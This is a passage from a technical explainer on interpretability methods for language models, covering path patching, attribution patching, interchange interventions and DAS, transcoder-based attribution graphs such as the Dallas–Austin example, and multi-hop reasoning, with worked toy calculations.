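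The patch on $s$ moves the output from 20 to 28, exactly as the hypothesis predicts, so it is a complete success even though it covers only 53 percent of the distance from 20 to 35. The two inputs also need different values of $c$. If $c$ were 4 in both, copying $s$ and copying the whole layer would both give 28, and we couldn't distinguish the two interventions.

### Following one route at a time

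A patch on one component changes everything downstream of it, so it doesn't show which later component reads the value. Path patching does. It comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, who studied how GPT-2 small works out that "Mary" should come next in a sentence like "While Mary and John were working at the office, John gave a book to". The units they traced were attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention layer, each of which decides for itself which positions to read. To measure how a sender head affects a receiver:

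1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a new one with three unrelated names, and save the output of every head in both runs.
2. Run the original sentence again. Give the sender its output from the new sentence and freeze every other head at its original output. Let the MLPs recompute, and record what arrives at the receiver.
3. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded value. Everything after the receiver recomputes normally.
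4. Measure how far the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls, averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Freezing the other heads blocks every route that passes through them, so what remains is the sender's direct effect on the receiver.

Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Three heads near the top copy a name to the final position. Four earlier heads steer those three away from the repeated name, John, and they depend in turn on heads that detect the repetition. To find out what the four steering heads pass on, the team copied in their outputs from sentences that changed the repeated name, its earlier position, or both. The resulting logit difference was close to

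$$2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where each $S$ is 1 if the signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. So the intermediate quantity is mostly a pointer to where John first appeared, plus a weaker record of the name itself. The full circuit, meaning the set of components that carries out the task, has 26 heads. When the team replaced every other head's output with an average, the logit difference was still 87 percent of its original size.

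Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths. Their starting point is that a network with two layers $f_0$ and $f_1$, each adding to the stream, computes

$$f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path to the output, and path patching can give each copy a different prompt. Every additional block doubles the number of paths, because each path can go through the block or around it. GPT-2 small has 12 attention blocks and 12 MLPs, so it has $2^{24}$ paths, or about 17 million, before counting separate heads or token positions. Nobody can test them all, so researchers have to start by guessing which ones matter.

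Those guesses can be far off. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard explanation of induction, in which a model completes "N" with "athan" if "Nathan" appeared earlier in the text. In this explanation, one head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head uses the mark to find and copy the right continuation. In a two-layer model, these paths explained only 28 percent of the later heads' effect on the model's loss, its error at predicting the next token. Adding further paths, including ones that draw on several recent tokens, raised this to 73.5 percent. Even 100 percent would show only that a set of paths is sufficient, because if a majority of identical components determines the output, any majority of them explains it perfectly.

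### Cheaper searches

Patching every connection separately takes one forward pass for each. Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC), a 2023 program, patches connections in turn and removes those that barely affect the output. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that when GPT-2 small had to complete a span of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 connections and rediscovered all five types of component that people had found by hand.

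Attribution patching replaces most of those runs with a derivative. If $e$ is the activity on some connection, the estimated effect of patching it is

$$\hat\Delta = (e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this number for every connection at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, found that the estimates match real patching poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 on a task of completing code documentation. Ranking connections by these estimates still recovered known circuits better overall than ACDC did. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* says this is because finding a circuit depends more on how the connections rank than on the exact size of their effects.

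The toy network shows where the error comes from. For a patch on $s$ alone, the derivative of $s \times c$ is 4 and the change in $s$ is 2, so the estimate is 8, which is exact. For a patch on $s$ and $c$ together, the estimate is $4 \cdot 2 + 5 \cdot 1 = 13$, but the output really rises by 15. The missing 2 is the product of the two changes, which a first-order estimate leaves out. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the second-order term,

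$$\hat\Delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top} H \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the change in activity and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. In the toy case, this adds exactly 2. They found that most of the error in real models arises in the layers after the patched component, so earlier corrections that looked only at the component itself had little chance of working. A version of their correction in five small steps cut the error by up to 82 percent on Llama-3.1-8B. The size of the second-order term relative to $\hat\Delta$ also flags which estimates to distrust, so researchers can correct only those.

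*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes another remedy, which averages the derivative over several points between the two runs. It also gives 15 in the toy case. All of these methods speed up the search for components, but none identifies the value a component holds.

### Comparing the network with an algorithm

To test a claim about values, researchers write down an algorithm with named variables and check whether swapping a variable's value has the same effect in the algorithm as in the network. This kind of patch is called an interchange intervention, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind it. The comparison needs an alignment, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines as a division of the network's internal values into one block for each variable and a leftover block for everything else, together with a rule for converting the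 state of each variable's block into a value of that variable.

Take a base input $x$ and a source input $x'$. Let $A(x; V \leftarrow x')$ be the algorithm's answer to $x$ when variable $V$ has the value it would have for $x'$, and let $N(x; V \leftarrow x')$ be the network's answer after the matching swap. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs in a dataset $D$ for which the two agree:

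$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x, x') \in D} \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(x; V \leftarrow x') = A(x; V \leftarrow x')\,\right].$$

Ideally, an algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two give the same output under every swap the alignment allows. In practice, researchers accept a high rate of agreement on a sample of swaps.

Swaps can distinguish between algorithms that give the same answer on every input. If the toy network had computed $ac$ and $bc$ and then added them, replacing $ac$ in the run on 2, 3, 4 with its value from the run on 6, 1, 5 would give $30 + 12 = 42$. No single value in the middle layer produces 42 when copied across, but copying $s$ gives 28, as expected if the network adds $a$ and $b$ first.

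The score needs a baseline, because an accuracy of 60 percent can mean very little when the output is yes or no. Many swaps then leave the right answer unchanged, and a network whose output doesn't change with the swap gets those pairs right.

### Learning which subspace to swap

In the toy network, one number stores only the sum. Suppose instead that the layer stores $n_1 = s + c$ and $n_2 = s - c$. The state for 2, 3, 4 is (9, 1), and the state for 6, 1, 5 is (12, 2). Copying only $n_1$ from the second state into the first gives (12, 1), which later layers decode as a sum of 6.5 and a $c$ of 5.5, for an output of 35.75. The sum is stored along the direction $(1, 1)$, across both numbers. Replacing only the part of the first state along that direction gives (11, 3), which decodes as a sum of 7 and a $c$ of 4, and the output is 28 again.

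Distributed alignment search (DAS), from *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns such directions. If the columns of $R$ are $k$ perpendicular directions of length 1, the swap is

$$\hat h = h + R R^{\top}(h' - h),$$

where $h$ is the base state and $h'$ the source state. Training leaves the network alone and adjusts $R$ until the output after the swap matches the algorithm's prediction. The test is the interchange accuracy on new pairs. The original method requires the researcher to choose $k$. Boundless DAS, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns the size of the subspace as well, which helped to extend the method to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. On a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, DAS was the best method for locating variables.

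The two experiments in the original paper show how a perfect score can mislead. One network classified whether things were equal, and the other whether one word's meaning entails another's. DAS found a perfect alignment for each relation. But the supposed entailment variable, unlike the equality variable, broke down into representations of the individual words, so that network may not have stored the relation.

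### States the model never normally enters

A patched state can be one that no prompt would produce. Mueller and colleagues defend copying from another prompt, rather than inserting zeros or noise, by arguing that each component then takes a value it really would take, but the combination of values may still be impossible. In the toy network, the successful patch creates a state in which two numbers add up to 7 although the larger of them is 3. This does no harm in the toy network because the later layers ignore $q$, but it might in another network.

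Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, constructed an example in which an intervention produces the intended output through a unit that natural inputs never activate. Their network has three hidden units and assigns an input to class A if any of them is active. Natural inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to an input from class B. The network then switches to class A, as intended, but for one of the two class-B inputs it does so only because the third unit becomes active. That switch therefore doesn't show how the network normally recognises class A.

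Grant and colleagues also measured three common types of intervention on real networks, including Boundless DAS, and found that all of them shifted states away from the natural distribution. As a partial remedy, they train the alignment to keep patched states close to natural ones with the same variable values. In an artificial task, this reduced a measure of the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while interchange accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The resulting alignments also transferred better to classes they hadn't seen. They caution that a smaller distance reduces the risk of activating a normally inactive unit but doesn't eliminate it.

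### Components that compensate

Removing a value that a model uses may have almost no effect. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three heads that copy the name, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes the same pattern between whole attention layers, where the replacement makes up about 70 percent of the loss, according to Heimersheim and Nanda. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds partial compensation across model sizes and families. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces some of this compensation to parts that already push against the answer in the intact model, so that portion may not be a takeover.

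Patching can be designed to avoid much of this problem. Copying a clean state into an altered run reveals a component even if a backup exists, since either one is enough to restore the answer. Path patching straight to the output freezes the later heads, so they can't compensate. Knowing when the list of backups is complete is harder. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from their circuit and from the full model and compared the results. Random choices of heads gave small gaps between the two, but a deliberate search found sets with gaps as large as 3.09, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. The circuit therefore lacks some of what the model can use for this task.

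### Patches that work through dormant routes

DAS looks for any subspace that produces the predicted output when patched. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how it may find one that the network doesn't use. Suppose a state contains a number $u$ that tracks some property but has no effect on the output, and a number $w$ that would change the output but is 0 on every natural prompt. The base state is $(u, w) = (-1, 0)$ and the source state is $(1, 0)$. Copying $u$ or $w$ alone doesn't change the output. But copying the part of the state along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)$ gives $(0, 1)$, which changes the output because $w$ is now 1. The patch appears to locate the property in this direction, even though the network never uses it to pass the property on.

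In the example, patching the two numbers separately reveals this failure, as does checking whether $w$ ever takes the value 1 naturally. But in a stream with thousands of dimensions, nobody knows in advance how to split the subspace. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that the problem extends beyond dormant directions, because linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into something that imitates the hypothesized variable. In one of its tests, an alignment made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural.

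### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

The definition of causal abstraction does not require the alignment to be linear. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that without such a limit, almost any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves that task. The proof mainly assumes that different inputs always lead to different hidden states. A sufficiently flexible map can then recover the input from the state, compute the value of any variable in the algorithm, and produce a new state that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The proof also assumes that every output is reachable from every layer and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

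The experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that can't do the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models with random weights on the same kind of sentences about Mary and John. With a non-linear map, interchange accuracy reached 100 percent. Linear maps came close to that only on a fully trained model.

One reply is that the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be learned from limited data. Sutter and colleagues themselves call such a map a form of extreme overfitting. One algorithm, which copies the first input, stayed near 50 percent even with their non-linear maps, apparently because the maps were too small. But this reply doesn't account for the Pythia result, since those scores came from sentences the map had not seen in training.

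The other reply is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that, at the time, there was no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly. That makes the restriction reasonable, though a linear search would miss such a variable if one existed. *Parasite Features* also shows that a variable found with a linear map isn't necessarily genuine. A more direct safeguard is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights, or with random labels as in Hewitt and Liang's control task. If the score is just as high there, it reflects the flexibility of the alignment rather than anything the network learned.

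## Tracing through a more readable substitute model

Patching can show that a head or layer matters for an answer, but not what it computes. Researchers can also train a second network to imitate part of the model using units people can interpret, then trace the computation through those units. This produces a map of the whole path from prompt to answer, but the map describes the substitute, so researchers still need to test the findings in the original model.

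### Why neurons and heads looked like poor units

The smallest ready-made units are the neurons in the MLPs, but many of them respond to unrelated things. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, mention neurons that respond to both academic citations and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which features share neurons. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues also note in *circuit-tracer* (2025) that neuron activations are often nonzero, which makes it hard to tell when a neuron is really active.

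Attention heads have the same problem. Some heads turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", but also form acronyms and copy words. He and colleagues cite an attempt to interpret GPT-2's heads that failed for more than 90 percent of them. One job can also be split between heads. About a quarter of the attention units that He and colleagues extracted were spread over several heads, so studying a single head would explain them only partly.

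### What a transcoder does

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features and rebuilds the same state from them. This describes what the state contains, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder instead imitates a computation. It receives an MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output $y$:

$$z = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

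Each row of the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the input direction that one feature responds to. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero if its value is below a threshold and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Each column of the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one feature adds to the output, in proportion to its value. There are often at least 32 times as many features as numbers in the input, so different concepts need not share a feature.

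Training keeps most features at zero on any one token. A simple version of the loss is

$$\|y - \hat y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

where the first term penalises a poor imitation and the second penalises activity. Raising $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse imitation. Researchers don't tell the transcoder which concepts to look for. They label each feature afterwards, using the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it favours.

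Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each of its features reads the stream at one layer but helps to reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones, with a separate decoder for each. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ therefore adds up contributions from all the features so far:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, z^{\ell'}.$$

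The training loss covers all layers together,

$$\sum_{\ell} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\!\left(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}\|\, z_i^{\ell}\right),$$

where $W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell}$ joins all the decoder vectors of feature $i$ in layer $\ell$. Because tanh levels off, making a strong feature stronger adds little to the penalty.

The extra decoders shorten the paths through the network. In many models the stream grows in magnitude from layer to layer, so a model has to keep amplifying old information or newer information will outweigh it. If every layer has its own transcoder, each round of amplification adds another feature and another step to the path. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1. In Ameisen and colleagues' comparison,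 the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders.

Shorter paths are easier to read but can leave out real steps. In the same example, the per-layer version also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the CLT version did not. If these features reinforce each other in the original model too, the CLT version has the wrong mechanism for that part.

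### Building an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model, but small errors build up across its layers. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the original to predict. The replacement doesn't match the original closely enough to explain a particular answer.

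Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. At every layer and position, they add the difference between the true MLP output and the reconstruction as a constant, called an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The attention patterns determine how much each position takes from each other position. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt, but it may respond differently to a change.

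With these parts frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error nodes and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ is the source's activation times a weight that is fixed for the prompt:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,\ell}\right)^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\; e_t.$$

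Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target detects. The matrix $J_{\ell \to t}$ collects the linear routes between them, either straight along the stream or through the frozen attention heads. It excludes routes through other features, because those appear in the graph as paths with several edges.

In a small graph with made-up numbers, a Dallas feature has strength 2 and its weight to a Texas feature is 1.5, so the edge between them is 3. An error node adds 1, which brings the Texas feature's input to 4. This is above the feature's threshold, so its strength is also 4. The score for "Austin" then receives $4 \times 0.5 = 2$ from Texas, $2 \times 0.25 = 0.5$ directly from Dallas, and 1.5 from a feature for "capital". These three edges add up to the full score of 4.

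Most nodes affect the answer through other nodes, so ranking them requires adding up paths. Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Austin then gets 0.5 of its input from Texas, 0.125 from Dallas and 0.375 from "capital", while Texas gets 0.75 from Dallas and 0.25 from the error node. The strength of a path is the product of its edges. Dallas has a direct influence of 0.125 on Austin and an influence of $0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.375$ through Texas, which makes 0.5 in total. The error node has 0.125. If $A$ is now the matrix of rescaled edges, $A^2$ covers the two-step paths, $A^3$ the three-step paths, and so on, so the total influence is

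$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I.$$

Because the calculation ignores signs, two strong paths that cancel each other out still make their source look important.

Pruning then keeps the top-ranked nodes that together account for about 80 percent of the total influence on the output, and the edges that carry about 98 percent of the remaining influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The node threshold is a matter of judgement. For one prompt that asks for an acronym, raising it from 80 to 95 percent increases the number of nodes kept from 55 to 236.

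Even a pruned graph can have tens of thousands of edges, so researchers combine related features into groups called supernodes. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and spellings. Only the word's first letter matters here, so researchers group the three features into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. *ADAG* (2026) proposes describing each feature by the input tokens that drive it and the outputs it contributes to, which could make automatic grouping easier.

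### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model from October 2024. Its opening example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could first work out that the state is Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

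The graph contains both routes. In the two-step route, Dallas features activate Texas features, while features for the word "capital" activate a group that favours naming some capital. The Texas features and this group together activate features for saying "Austin" and also raise the score for "Austin" directly. The shortcut consists of positive edges from Dallas features to Austin features, with no Texas feature in between.

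To test the graph in Haiku itself, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their original strength. They had fixed the labels and groups beforehand, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

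The swap test checks a more specific prediction. The researchers made a second graph for the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found the California features there. When they inhibited the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

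These results are good evidence that Haiku uses the Texas step. Neither test measures how much the shortcut contributes, because inhibiting Dallas weakens both routes and the swap changes only the Texas features.

The method also guarantees part of the agreement between graph and model. During an intervention, it holds the MLP outputs at their altered values up to a chosen layer and keeps the attention patterns frozen, so within those layers the direct effects of one feature on another must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer. Setting a feature to zero is often too weak to change the answer, perhaps because the features capture only part of the mechanism, so the edits can be extreme. Larger edits may push the model into states it never normally enters, a concern raised in the previous section.

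Hanna and colleagues reproduced the example in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google, using their open-source library circuit-tracer. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their strength on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303. The remaining probability of "Austin" could come from the shortcut or from an incomplete swap.

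The *circuit-tracer* library computes a graph from a single prompt, displays it for users to label, and runs the interventions. By default it traces back from the ten most likely next tokens, or from fewer if they cover 95 percent of the probability. It needs a transcoder for every MLP in the model. Training these takes a lot of compute, so most users rely on published ones. The package page lists transcoders for models as large as Gemma-3 27B, and users can run the tool on some smaller models through the Neuronpedia website without writing code.

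### How much the graphs explain

The CLT for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token, and its normalised reconstruction error is 21.7 percent. Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases, which include two-digit addition and the planning of rhymes, come from that quarter, and they say that even these accounts cover only a small fraction of the mechanism.

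One reason tracing fails is that error nodes feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. In the toy graph, the error node accounts for an eighth of the influence on the answer. In one representative comparison on the 18-layer model, the prompt's tokens accounted for only 61 percent of the influence with a CLT, and 37 percent with per-layer transcoders. Unusual text makes this worse. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request written in scrambled capitals, which Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes at the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the graph doesn't show what led to the refusal.

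A graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. They are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers, a researcher has to know that these features could have been active. Lindsey and colleagues found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

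Each graph covers one prompt and one output token, and combining graphs is difficult. Ameisen and colleagues collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" but found no feature active on all of them, because the transcoder had split "say during" into many narrower features. They also computed prompt-independent weights between features. Many of the strongest weights linked features that were never active together, so these weights had no effect in practice. Restricting the analysis to a narrow task such as addition gave much clearer results.

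### Neurons reconsidered

Two studies from 2026 suggest that neurons are better units than most researchers thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons with SAE features used the MLP's output, where a final matrix has already mixed the neurons together. They instead used the activity of the neurons themselves, without training a transcoder. In Llama 3.1 8B, this made the circuits for matching a verb to its subject about 100 times smaller. When they also switched to an attribution method with rules like those of the R-lens, about 200 neurons were enough to account for almost all of the behaviour. On questions about cities, states and capitals, they found small sets of neurons that map a city to its state, and steering those neurons changed the answer.

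In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features nearly duplicate a single neuron. Such a feature detects almost the same direction as the neuron and writes almost the same direction to the stream. These near-copies are a minority of features but account for about half or more of the activity in late layers. The researchers also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. For most transcoder sizes, the majority of features found in both were near-copies of neurons. A transcoder with a million features had only about 22,000 that recurred, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activity separately).

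Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat neurons on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result when they kept each layer's most active neurons and dropped the rest. But when they trained one linear map to correct the output of the kept neurons, the model's predictions stayed closer to the original than with transcoders, even though the MLP outputs were further off. Some of what a transcoder reproduces therefore seems to make little difference to the predictions.

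Transcoders still separate some concepts that neurons mix. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 percent of cases, while the best-matching neuron did so in almost none. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons with mixed meanings are active in one layer, while the transcoder has cleaner features for red that combine two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski aren't sure whether the model itself uses such combinations. A researcher reading a graph therefore has more reason to trust a step through a feature that closely matches a neuron than a step through one that might not reappear after retraining.

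### Why attention went where it did

Frozen attention patterns leave the largest gap in these graphs. A graph shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to that token. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", and the graph traces this back to the earlier "Sally". That explains very little, because it leaves out how the model selected that word from all the others. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War with "B", the graph traces the answer back to the letter B but doesn't show how the model chose 1945. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this gap made the graph essentially useless.

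Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the method in July 2025. A head scores each pair of positions before softmax turns the scores into an attention pattern. In a standard head, the score is a product of the stream $x_q$ at the position that is looking (the query) and the stream $x_k$ at the position it might look at (the key). If $x_q$ is a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$, and $x_k$ a sum of features $v_j$ with strengths $\beta_j$, then

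$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \beta_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the largest terms show which pairs attracted the head's attention. If the aunt is called Mary Sue and the text ends with "Aunt Mary", two kinds of pair have large terms. A "Mary" feature at the query matches a "token after Mary" feature at the key, and a feature for the names of aunts and uncles at the query matches the same kind of feature at the earlier name.

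A researcher also needs to know which heads carried a given edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. Kamath and colleagues avoided this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer instead of transcoders. Each edge then spans a single layer, and its attention part is a sum over that layer's heads. But effects through the MLPs are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for one prompt.

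For the multiple-choice question, the important heads responded to a "correct answer" feature at the key. Weakening this feature at 1945 and adding it to another option changed the model's answer to that option. The trace went only one step further back, because error nodes hid most of what had activated the feature.

A model may not compute the intermediate quantity one would expect. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that Haiku, when asked whether a banana is yellow, recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with "yellow". Some attention heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and others when they do not, and their outputs lead to "Yes" or "No". Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the input to these heads' queries flipped the answer. The same heads seem to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without clear evidence that the model computes the sum first.

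The method explains scores better than attention. Softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a head may attend to one word mainly because the others scored lower. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Many models also rotate queries and keys according to their position in the text, which the simple formula leaves out.

He and colleagues replace the attention layers as well. Their low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, learns to reproduce an attention layer's output with thousands of small heads, each of which writes along a single direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, each layer's 32 heads become about 32,000, of which 128 are active at each token. Groups of these heads share the weights that determine which tokens they attend to, so attention is divided less finely than the output. In April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp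 Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could make graphs with both transcoders and Lorsa for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. For each Lorsa node, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention. Their example is the Dallas prompt.

Researchers can also simplify the model instead of the description. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. After this training, accounting for 90 percent of the attention-carried effects in a set of graphs took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than in ordinary GPT-2. The simpler explanation applies to the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

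### Compared with path patching

Path patching and attribution graphs both follow an effect along chosen routes, but they differ in most other respects.

| | Path patching | Attribution graph |
|---|---|---|
| Network traced | The original model | A substitute fitted to one prompt |
| Units | Usually heads and MLPs | Transcoder features |
| Held fixed | Outputs of heads outside the chosen route | Attention patterns, normalisation denominators, error nodes |
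| Needed beforehand | Matched prompts and a guess about the route | Trained transcoders, one prompt and an output |
| Left to interpret | What each component computes | What each feature means and which ones belong together |

In the sentence about Mary and John, a standard attribution graph could trace the answer back to "Mary". Because it freezes attention, it would miss the four heads that steer later heads away from "John".

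Patching misses whatever its two prompts share. An attribution graph includes every active feature that contributes to the output, so the "say a capital" feature appears without a second prompt. For the same reason, the graph also includes many routine features, such as the many nodes in arithmetic prompts that only mark that the text is about numbers.

Lindsey et al. argue that guessing is the harder part of the older approach, and that it gets harder as models become more capable. They report that an experienced reader with a graph can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours, not counting the tests. These times apply only when the method works, and researchers must first train the transcoder. The two methods can also be used together. He et al. used path patching to find which of their thousands of Lorsa heads take part in a given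 task.

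## Multi-hop questions and the unspoken middle step

To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model needs two facts: John Lennon performed the song, and Lennon's spouse was Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question. Lennon, who appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, is its bridge entity. If $e_1$ is the song, and the functions $r_1$ and $r_2$ look up a performer and a spouse, then

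$$e_2 = r_1(e_1), \qquad e_3 = r_2(e_2),$$

where $e_2$ is the bridge and $e_3$ the answer. The bridge is a convenient target for lenses and patches because it has a name that researchers know in advance. But a model can also reach "Yoko Ono" without it.

### Answers that skip the bridge

"Imagine" and "Yoko Ono" occur together in many texts, so a model may have learned a direct link between them. Or it may produce Yoko Ono as a popular guess for the spouse of any performer. With either shortcut, the model can answer correctly without first identifying Lennon.

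Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, screened for these shortcuts with two shortened prompts. "The spouse of the performer is" leaves out the song, and "The spouse of Imagine is" leaves out the relation. If a model answered "Yoko Ono" to either, they dropped the question for that model. This left between 70,334 and 74,056 of the 82,020 questions, depending on the model. The checks don't catch a model that has memorised the answer to the full question.

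In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) built chains of up to six facts from Wikidata, a public database, and rejected any chain in which two non-neighbouring entities were directly linked in the database. They also rejected chains in which one entity's name contains the name of a later entity, as "University of Oslo" contains "Oslo". They counted a chain for a model only if the model answered correctly when asked about each fact separately.

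Pan and colleagues report that accuracy drops by nearly a factor of three once direct shortcuts are screened out. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet combined the facts in only 8.4 percent of cases and GPT-4o in 7.6 percent. The rate depended heavily on the kind of bridge. Claude's rate was 82.6 percent when the bridge was a country and 6.7 percent when it was a year. Overall accuracy on two-hop questions therefore depends on the mix of questions as well as on the model.

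Detkov and colleagues tested three large open models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with written reasoning switched off. From memory, the models correctly answered 37 to 64 percent of two-hop questions, but at most 12 percent of questions with four or more hops. When the prompt stated the facts, under invented names and mixed with sixteen decoy chains, the same models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94 percent of three-hop questions. The models can therefore follow a short chain when given the facts. Their main difficulty seems to be retrieving a second fact from memory when the starting point is something they have only just worked out.

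### A second lookup that starts too late

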